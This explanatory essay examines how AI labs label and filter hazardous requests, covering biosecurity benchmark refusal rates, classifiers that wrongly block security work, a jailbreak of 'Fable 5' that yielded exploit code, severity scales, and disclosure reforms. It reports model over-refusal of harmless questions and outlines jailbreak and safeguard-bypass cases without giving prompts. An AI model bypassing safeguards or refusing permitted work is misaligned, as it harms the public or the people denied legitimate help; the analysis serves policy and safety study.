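A lab can reduce false alarms by raising the cutoff or by making the classifier more accurate, but raising the cutoff also increases misses. If a filter with d = 2 starts with 50 percent false alarms and 2 percent misses, cutting false alarms by 85 percent through the cutoff alone would raise misses to 29 percent. Anthropic says its classifier became better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones and still generally triggers on harmful requests. The announcement gave no miss rate, so readers can't tell how much of the reduction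 in false alarms came from better accuracy.

### Measuring both errors at once

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in July, measured both kinds of error in 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen specialists with doctorates in fields such as virology and biosecurity wrote its 542 questions, and each question had to be approved by consensus over three rounds of review.

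The experts sorted biological topics into three sets:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 questions) covers a tiny, especially dangerous part of biology. Marshall and colleagues want developers to keep this material out of training data and refuse questions about it from everyone, except vetted researchers who test the safeguards.
- **Biomedical DURC** (149 questions), short for dual-use research of concern, covers research methods with notable potential for misuse. Models should refuse the general public but answer verified scientists who have institutional oversight.
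- **Related Biology** (144 questions) covers harmless material, including general or well-known facts about risky subjects. Models should answer everyone.

The team asked each model every question ten times, producing about 280,000 responses. Three other AI models then voted on whether each response contained the requested information. The table shows selected results, with the first two sets combined as hazardous.

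| Model | Hazardous questions answered | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.5% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (July) | 26.5% | About 2% or less |
| GPT-5.5 (July) | 47.7% | About 2% or less |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.4% | About 2% or less |

Most of the 52 models err towards answering too much. The majority refused less than 2 percent of the harmless questions, and only Anthropic had a model that refused much more than 80 percent of the hazardous ones. Many of the most permissive models were old, small or open-weight, so leading models are generally stricter than the full list suggests. Anthropic's most heavily protected models err towards refusing too much. Their mistaken refusals were mostly about subjects close to the boundary, and these models were more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well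 as practical ones.

An AI model can be stricter without being more accurate. In the cost model, Sonnet 4.6's two error rates correspond to a d of about 2.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's July rates to about 2.7 or more. These figures are rough because scores close to 100 percent are hard to convert to d. But they suggest that the two systems distinguished hazardous questions from harmless ones about equally well, and that Sonnet 4.6 refused on weaker evidence.

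Better accuracy can reduce one error without increasing the other. Between May and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the hazardous questions rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while its score on harmless questions changed by at most about two points. Nearly all of its July refusals came from a filter outside the model that had produced none in May. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67 to 52 percent and Grok 4.20's from 80 to 68 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at 95 percent. An access policy based on the May results would have been out of date within weeks.

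One topic, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety, accounted for more than 40 percent of the hazardous questions that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question about it. Every developer may have overlooked the same danger, or the experts may have rated the topic too high, since BioTIER defines errors as disagreements with their judgement. Either way, agreement between labs is poor evidence that they have the hazard level right.

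BioTIER counts a useless reply to a hazardous question the same as an accurate one, provided it contains the kind of information requested, so the test doesn't measure how much help an answer would give. It also leaves out jailbreaks and long conversations, so a model with a high score may still be easy to misuse. Several AI firms helped pay for the benchmark's development, though Marshall and colleagues report that funders had no role in its content or analysis.

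The results also complicate the case for strict filters at any one company. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous questions. SecureBio, the organisation behind the benchmark, argues in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that even the strongest safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. Someone whom Claude refuses can ask another model, while a scientist who relies on Claude loses time. This is a good argument against blocking questions that less capable models answer well, but a much weaker one against blocking questions that only the newest models can answer. BioTIER also doesn't show which of DeepSeek's answers were accurate.

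### False alarms and misses in live systems

Reliable false-alarm rates for working scientists and defenders don't seem to be public. The nearest figure for Fable 5 is Anthropic's early estimate, reported by Tech Jacks Solutions, that the classifier triggers a fallback in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US took this as a false-positive rate and reported that the classifier wrongly blocked significantly more security prompts in testing. Common terms such as "CVE" (an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws) often triggered a fallback.

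The two reports are compatible. Anthropic's figure includes correct blocks and is an average over all users, most of whom presumably aren't doing security work. If 4 percent of sessions involved security and all of them triggered a fallback, the average could still be below 5 percent. SC Media noted Anthropic's admission that the guardrails were "still stricter than would be ideal".

Misses look rare in the tests reported by The Hacker News (2026). One external partner found that Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful single-turn requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits or evading defences, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques. Single-turn tests are limited, however, because an attacker can split a project into many requests that each look harmless.

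OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. They can interrupt work, including long-running agentic tasks. OpenAI also refuses more kinds of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. The cost model supports this if the assessment is sound, since a higher chance that a request is hazardous justifies a lower cutoff for refusal. But a defender whom OpenAI wrongly considers higher risk will have more harmless requests refused. OpenAI reported in its safety overview that Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones, but that result covers many subjects and may not hold for security work.

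From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, so they would have missed any hazardous output there. Constantin, citing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, reported that about 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the classifiers. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) stresses that the same setting turned off the logging of suspicious requests, so reviewers had nothing to look at.

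Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything users had sent in that period, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but staff would not have seen any misuse that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

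Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that other similar gaps were now more likely. Mowshowitz thought this was the right thing to worry about and noted that such mistakes often last a long time.

Nobody noticed the missing filter for eleven months, but people objected to Fable 5's restrictions within two days of its launch. Users who are refused can complain at once, while someone who gets dangerous help has good reason to keep quiet. If harm follows, the victims may never learn that an AI model was involved.

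Labs therefore must search for misses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations, including biological misuse, that its investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases give only a minimum count of misuse, because investigators can't count what they don't find. In another incident on the contractor platforms, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to its models, including Mythos Preview, which they could use without biological filters for about two weeks.

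Users can also overlook false alarms if a lab hides them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to make Fable 5's safeguards on frontier AI development visible after criticism from researchers. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned of more false positives as it refined the classifiers. While the safeguards were invisible, a researcher who got a poor answer might have blamed the model's limited ability.

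One publicised miss can quickly lead a lab to tighten its filters. In June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it couldn't check their nationality in real time.

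Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that many could find the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor. If its description is right, though, it accepted more false alarms to prevent a miss that posed little danger, as a designator who fears blame would.

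### Labelling data instead of requests

Request filters offer little protection when a model is open-weight. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite a survey in which 61.5 percent of the potentially dangerous biological AI tools were fully open source. Another approach is to restrict the data that developers need to train such tools.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels based on what the data could teach an AI model.

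| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals cross between species, persist or avoid detection | Users with accredited identities |
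| 3 | What affects how human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approved uses |
| 4 | What makes altered viruses more dangerous to people than known natural ones | Users or projects screened in advance |

For levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they run their programs and can take out only checked results. Rules based on the levels would cover newly created data, including data from privately funded work.

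The evidence comes from models whose developers deliberately left out viral data. ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests without viral proteins in its training data. Evo 2, a genome model, did poorly on tasks involving human viruses after its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms. Its predictions about human viruses improved when some of the researchers behind the proposal trained it further on that kind of data.

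These results are good evidence that viral data contributes to the capability, but they mainly concern genetic and protein sequences, which are level 1 data. The higher levels are based on the assumption that measurements of what a virus does are especially useful for training dangerous models. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that this assumption needs more testing, and that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences, the levels will need revision.

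Chan and colleagues also infer from the Evo 2 experiment that if a developer leaves data out of training, someone who has both the model and the data can partly undo the exclusion. This supports controlling the data at its source. It also shows a limit of the proposal, which would not restrict existing data.

The lead scientist would assign a level before collecting any data, ideally using a simple tool. An institutional or regional committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. A new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, would write the rules and review the most worrying types of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. As under the 2015 pathogen rules, the person who bears the burden of a high level would make the first decision, but here a committee would review every decision.

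Bloomfield and colleagues want fixed rules because the older policies relied on vague predictions by scientists and local committees. If a rule specifies a virus family, a type of measurement and an amount of data, a scientist can't lower the hazard level by sounding optimistic about the results. An auditor can also check the label without guessing what the scientist believed. Fixed rules should therefore be harder to game than case-by-case judgement.

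In the draft, every level above 0 still applies to data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something, the same phrase Bloomfield and colleagues criticise in the older policies. They expect the board to replace it with specific lists, but until then a scientist would have to predict what a model might learn.

Specific lists would create different opportunities for evasion. A laboratory could stop just below a limit on the amount of data or divide one project into several. If the level depends on the type of measurement, it could choose a slightly different one. Companies and universities would also have a reason to lobby the board over what goes on the list. Still, one public dispute about a rule is easier to follow than thousands of private judgements.

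Fixed types also get some cases wrong even when everyone is honest. The rule will restrict some harmless data of a listed type and miss some dangerous data that isn't listed. All the types named in the draft concern viruses, so data about bacteria and toxins would be level 0. The 2015 pathogen list similarly left out coronaviruses. An expert reviewing each dataset might catch such omissions, but could also be persuaded to let hazardous data through.

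Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the board review the rules regularly. They would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly can then save lives. The data would still be as useful for training a dangerous model, but withholding it would do more harm than before.

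## Who decides how serious a reported jailbreak is?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted access to the model because of a reported jailbreak. Officials called the jailbreak a national security threat, while Anthropic thought it was minor. The industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak, so each side acted on its own judgement.

Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend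 access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had read a report that it believed had prompted the order, and described the findings as a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no lab could release anything. But it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

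David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave the administration's side in a post quoted by IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but "Dario refused." A credible source is a good reason to investigate a report quickly, but it doesn't show how much harm the jailbreak could do.

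The severity was still contested two weeks later, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had tested the company's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

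The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of what this jailbreak could do, since weaker models reproduced the results. However, Anthropic ran those tests itself, and did not mention in its first statement that Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of the flaws.

Officials may also have worried that the jailbreak pointed to weak safeguards. If researchers can get past a filter within days of launch, someone else may find a more dangerous way through, even if the first one exposes nothing important. A rating based only on what a jailbreak unlocks would leave out this risk. CNAS notes that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had developed its own jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours. Anthropic, however, said that thousands of hours of testing had turned up no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests.

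### A draft scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scorer rates a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
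| Breadth | How many different attack tasks does it work on? | A single software flaw | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

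The scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The final level can't be lower than the calculated one, but it may be higher, for example if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon or if it becomes more dangerous in combination with others.

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic's examples include a CJS-4 rating for a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack. A harmless example of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

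Another set of examples involves Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software. Suppose someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and gets it to find this flaw when no other tool or model can. The capability gain is large, so the jailbreak is serious. If someone gets the model to do exactly the same thing today, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

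It makes sense to measure severity by capability gain. Some early jailbreak tests counted a success whenever a model stopped refusing, even if its answer was useless. One published jailbreak got GPT-4 to answer questions about explosives, but the answers contained nothing anyone could act on. A rating that left out capability gain would count that as a serious failure.

### How a scorer could game it

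Under the draft, a jailbreak that scores 0 on capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of the other three axes. It could be public, easy to use and effective on every kind of attack, and still get CJS-0 if the scorer decides that it gives attackers nothing new. If it scores 1 instead, the other three axes count in full. The temptation to shade a score is therefore greatest when the scorer is choosing between 0 and 1 on capability gain.

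The draft doesn't name an outside scorer, so in practice the lab judges how serious its own models' jailbreaks are. The lab also chooses which tools and models to use for comparison, as it does with Fable 5's output categories. The test setup can affect the result, because a weaker model may find a flaw if testers point it to the right file and let it try fifty times, but miss the same flaw when it has to search a whole codebase.

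By Anthropic's account of its own tests, the Amazon finding would probably score zero on capability gain and so be rated CJS-0. That rating would have supported Anthropic's side of the June dispute. The scale could still be sound, since a jailbreak that reveals only what anyone can get elsewhere is probably minor. But officials who disagreed would have had to challenge the comparison with other models, which they could do only with access to the tests.

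The baseline also changes as rival models improve. The same jailbreak then gives attackers less that they couldn't get elsewhere, so its rating falls even though the model and its safeguards haven't changed. If a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards, every other lab's jailbreaks look less severe. Each rating may be accurate even as the total help available to attackers grows. A lab could also get a lower rating by waiting to score a report until a comparable model comes out.

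Adding the scores creates another problem, because a jailbreak that gets 4 for capability gain and 0 on every other axis has the same total as one that gets 1 on all four. The first might expose a single devastating flaw, while the second gives a little help with a few tasks. A jailbreak that revealed only Log4Shell in 2021 could have been a case of the first kind, because a technique that works on only one flaw scores 0 for breadth. The draft lets the scorer raise the level when a jailbreak reveals a new and critical flaw in widely used software, but a lab that wants a low level can leave the calculated one in place. The lab can also choose low scores at the start, which the rule against lowering the final level doesn't prevent.

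A jailbreak's discoverability score drops to 0 if the researcher who found it keeps it confidential, so a lab can get a less severe rating by persuading the researcher to stay quiet. Publishing the jailbreak raises the score. That is reasonable, since publication does increase the danger, but it would be a mistake to pay researchers according to a score they can raise by making a jailbreak more dangerous.

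The rating can also affect who hears about a jailbreak. Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly about "significant jailbreaks", and to start work immediately on preliminary defences against the most severe class. If Anthropic rates a jailbreak too low, officials who might have disputed the rating may never learn about the jailbreak.

CNAS proposes a rival test in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate it. Three of its four axes resemble those in the CJS draft: how broadly the jailbreak works, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people could obtain the technique. The fourth, depth, measures whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long autonomous task. Depth matters because a model that works unsupervised for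 hours can do far more damage than one that answers a single question.

Government scorers would have no product to protect, but the NSA's fear of blame and its own interest in hacking tools could bias its jailbreak ratings as well as its model ratings.

### What labs and researchers want

Labs have several reasons to rate reports low. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, set them out in an August 2026 essay, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*. They point out that labs like to boast about how well their models withstand outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. Since June, a lab also has to consider that a high rating might lead the government to take its model off the market.

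Legal liability may give labs a reason to avoid rating a report at all. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's dangers could later help someone sue the lab for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this might explain some unanswered reports, though they say understaffing or disorganisation could also be the cause. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply, which is consistent with either explanation.

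Researchers have the opposite incentive. A higher severity rating earns them more money if a programme pays by severity, and more attention even if they are unpaid. They can choose the most alarming example from many attempts, or describe a narrow technique as a general one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who complain that labs underrate jailbreaks, both work on finding them, so they also have an interest in higher ratings. Gleave's experience is still useful evidence, because FAR.AI tests models for many labs before release. He reports that labs listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee to act.

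Ratings from two biased raters could still be informative if outsiders could see both ratings and the reasons for them. A large gap between the lab's rating and the finder's would show which reports an independent expert should review. At most labs, though, outsiders can't see the ratings or the reasons.

### Bounties and silence

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The lab then grades the submission against a rubric that the researcher hasn't seen.

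The agreements have no obvious end date. Anthropic's covers "even resolved" jailbreaks unless the company expressly consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". The agreements don't clearly allow the finder to tell a government, or to warn another company if the jailbreak also works on its model. So if the first lab rates the jailbreak too low, the people best able to notice the mistake may be unable to find out about the jailbreak.

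Some secrecy is necessary because an attacker could use a published jailbreak before the lab fixes it, and the exact prompts may remain dangerous afterwards if they work on other models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential. They would let researchers report jailbreaks to governments and other affected labs, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period.

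Anthropic already does much of this for cybersecurity. Anyone can submit a jailbreak of Fable 5 through its new cyber programme without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing, which removes one reason to exaggerate but also gives skilled people less reason to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see no greater risk in cyber than in weapons, so they think Anthropic is more open about cyber because of outside pressure after the June suspension. Another possible reason, which they don't discuss, is that a description of a software flaw helps defenders repair it, while a weapons recipe has little defensive use.

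Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers a disclosure programme unsuitable because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google relies instead on reporting buttons inside its products.

Google has a point, because a jailbreak often reflects a general weakness that engineers can't remove with a single patch. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, and Anthropic trained a filter against the Amazon technique in less than three weeks. If a fix would be slow, that is also a reason to learn about the problem early. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's buttons, they found no way to describe a method rather than a single bad answer, and no way to track a report.

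Outside graders haven't given Google much reason to change. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in its Summer 2026 Safety Index. OpenAI and Anthropic got the same grade, although they run bounty programmes for jailbreaks.

### Lessons from software security

Software companies have faced similar disputes for decades. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a software flaw from 0 to 10, and Anthropic drew on it for the CJS scale. The maker, the person who found the flaw and a public database can each score it, so a customer who distrusts the maker's score may be able to check it against another.

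A shared scale hasn't been enough to decide which flaws to fix first. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, cites research that found choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. The basic CVSS score measures how bad a flaw could be in theory. It doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers can reach the affected system or how much that system matters. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has since stopped using CVSS to set federal repair deadlines and moved to a decision procedure that includes more of this context.

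Another system estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can help an organisation cover the same risk with about an eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based strategy requires. It uses attack data from several security companies. Similar data would be hard to collect for jailbreaks of closed models, because usually only the lab can see the private conversations in which attackers use them. Adding a question about real-world use to the CJS scale would make the ratings more relevant, but it would also give the lab another score that outsiders couldn't check.

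The same jailbreak is much more dangerous against a model that can operate a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot. A lab can rate the jailbreak in general, but each customer would need to judge how serious it is for them. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most organisations never made that judgement for CVSS scores.

Two people can also choose different scores even when the axes are clear. The Air Force technicians who inspected identical metal specimens had very different false-alarm rates. Before anyone relies on CJS levels, trained scorers from several organisations should rate the same set of jailbreaks without seeing each other's answers. If they often disagree about capability gain, small differences between published ratings won't mean much, and a convenient score will be easy to defend as an honest one.

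The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it rates will have trouble gaining trust, and suggests moving the work to a broader body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that sets widely used security guidelines. The newsletter's writer has a stake in this recommendation, as a founding member of OWASP's project to develop its own scoring system for AI flaws, but the concern about ownership is reasonable.

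The newsletter also warns that every company and regulator will invent its own scale, as happened with software flaws before CVSS. That may already be happening. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed another CVSS-style system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Those are close to three of the four CJS axes, which suggests that the labs may at least agree on what to measure, although the scale would still belong to the industry whose models it rates.

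### Coordinated disclosure and a clearinghouse

In software, coordinated disclosure makes the maker's own severity rating matter less. A researcher reports a flaw privately and agrees to wait, often for a few months, before publishing it so that the affected companies can fix it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute, has helped arrange this since 1988. It takes in reports, contacts the affected companies, helps set a publication date and publishes an advisory once fixes are available. A company can still call a flaw trivial, but other experts can judge that rating once the flaw is public.

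Several groups want something similar for AI. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarised a proposal by 34 experts for a standard report form and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to everyone affected. The experts were concerned about AI flaws in general, including bad mental health advice and sexual images made without consent. Researchers often reported a flaw to only one developer when several had the same problem, or didn't report it at all.

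Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year and check the identity of the people who submit them. Its staff would grade each jailbreak against a common rubric, and outside specialists would check whether the model's answers were dangerous. It would notify all affected labs and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a deadline after which the finder could publish. The labs would jointly pay for bounties, and the clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

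Having a clearinghouse rate jailbreaks would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, because neither the lab nor the finder would choose the rating. The labs would still help write the rubric and provide much of the money, similar to how bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies. A bond issuer can switch to a more generous agency, but a lab couldn't if there were only one clearinghouse and researchers chose to report there. A lab could still threaten to leave or stop paying. The clearinghouse's collection of working jailbreaks would also make it an attractive target for thieves.

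Until a clearinghouse exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want labs to publish their rubrics in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. Ideally, a finder who disagreed with a rating could appeal to an independent expert. If the lab overruled that expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the lab would count it in published statistics. Outsiders could then see if a lab regularly overruled experts to lower its ratings.

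In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is at an early stage, and labs don't have to respond to the reports they receive through it.

Any of these bodies would find it harder to act quickly. Software companies usually get weeks or months to fix a flaw, but Anthropic says it had 90 minutes in June. To influence a decision like that, a clearinghouse would need people on call who could reproduce the jailbreak, try it on rival models and issue a provisional rating the same day. Officials would also have to be willing to wait for that rating.

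## Do outside checks make the labels more accurate?

An independent clearinghouse would take over jailbreak ratings from the labs, and many reformers want outsiders to check model ratings too. Outside checkers can also be biased, especially if the company being checked picks and pays them. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from an experiment on factory pollution in India, in which researchers changed the checkers' incentives and then took their own measurements to test whether the checkers' reports were truthful.

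### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's air and water, and report to the state regulator.

The audit rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. It could lose its certification for inaccurate reports, and a plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

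*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about $480 for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

To check the reports' accuracy, the researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants again, unannounced. For particulate matter from boiler chimneys, auditors working under the old system reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit, and they put 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. The second measurements found 59 percent of plants over the limit and 19 percent in that band. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

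Car ratings also bunch near tax boundaries, but some carmakers did adjust their cars. In Gujarat, the second measurements ruled out the possibility that plants had cleaned up just enough to pass.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of them, chosen at random, followed new rules. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central fund, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient auditor or negotiate the fee. The college staff re-measured a random 20 percent of the readings. Auditors knew this percentage but not which plants the staff would visit.

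In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the second measurements got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter got $800 and the least accurate quarter got $700.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell from 29 percent of readings to about 5 percent. Some cheating continued. For particulates, auditors still reported 39 percent of plants in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the second measurements.

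Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Higher profits don't explain it either, because the fee rose by about $420 per audit while doing the work properly cost about $520 more.

Average pollution at the plants under the new rules also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the drop comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

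The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, but the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so a plant slightly over it had little reason to clean up, even with an honest auditor. More accurate labels changed behaviour mainly where an unfavourable label had serious consequences.

The experiment can't show how much each new rule contributed, because the sample was too small to test them separately. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the affected plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, which suggests that the bonus helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on each other. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody took second measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business if they weren't randomly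 assigned.

About nine in ten of the plants made textiles, and in any given year roughly three in ten filed no audit, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The general lesson is more likely to hold, because other research supports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

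### Which parts would work for AI?

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could charge each lab a fee and pay evaluators from the pooled fees, regardless of what they find.

Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI, because few organisations can test a leading model's ability to help with bioweapons or cyberattacks, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Drawing lots among three evaluators would still stop a lab from choosing the most lenient one, but if the same three evaluate the same few labs for years, each will have relationships to protect.

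Second measurements are the hardest to transfer to AI. In Gujarat, a second team could visit about ten days later, sample the same outlet with the same equipment and compare the result with a numerical limit. Some AI results can be checked in a similar way. Anyone with access to the same version of a model can rerun a benchmark for building exploits, or check how often the model refuses a set of jailbreaks.

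But a designation usually goes beyond such results. Whether a model removes "existing bottlenecks" for attackers depends on how someone interprets that phrase, and rerunning the test won't settle that. When METR and Anthropic examined the evidence on AI-accelerated research, researchers at both were very unsure how to combine it, so a third team might only have added another opinion. Trials with people can be repeated, but a study of whether a model helps novices plan a bioweapon needs new participants and expert graders each time.

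Paying evaluators for accuracy has the same weakness, because it requires a right answer to compare theirs with. If a regulator paid evaluators for agreeing with a second team, each team would have a reason to give whatever answer it expected from the other. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by Rahman, in which the person in charge secretly changes what is being monitored and checks whether the monitor reports the change. An AI regulator could do this by training a model to hide a known ability, then paying evaluators who find it. This would show which evaluators can detect hidden abilities, but not which interpret ambiguous results well.

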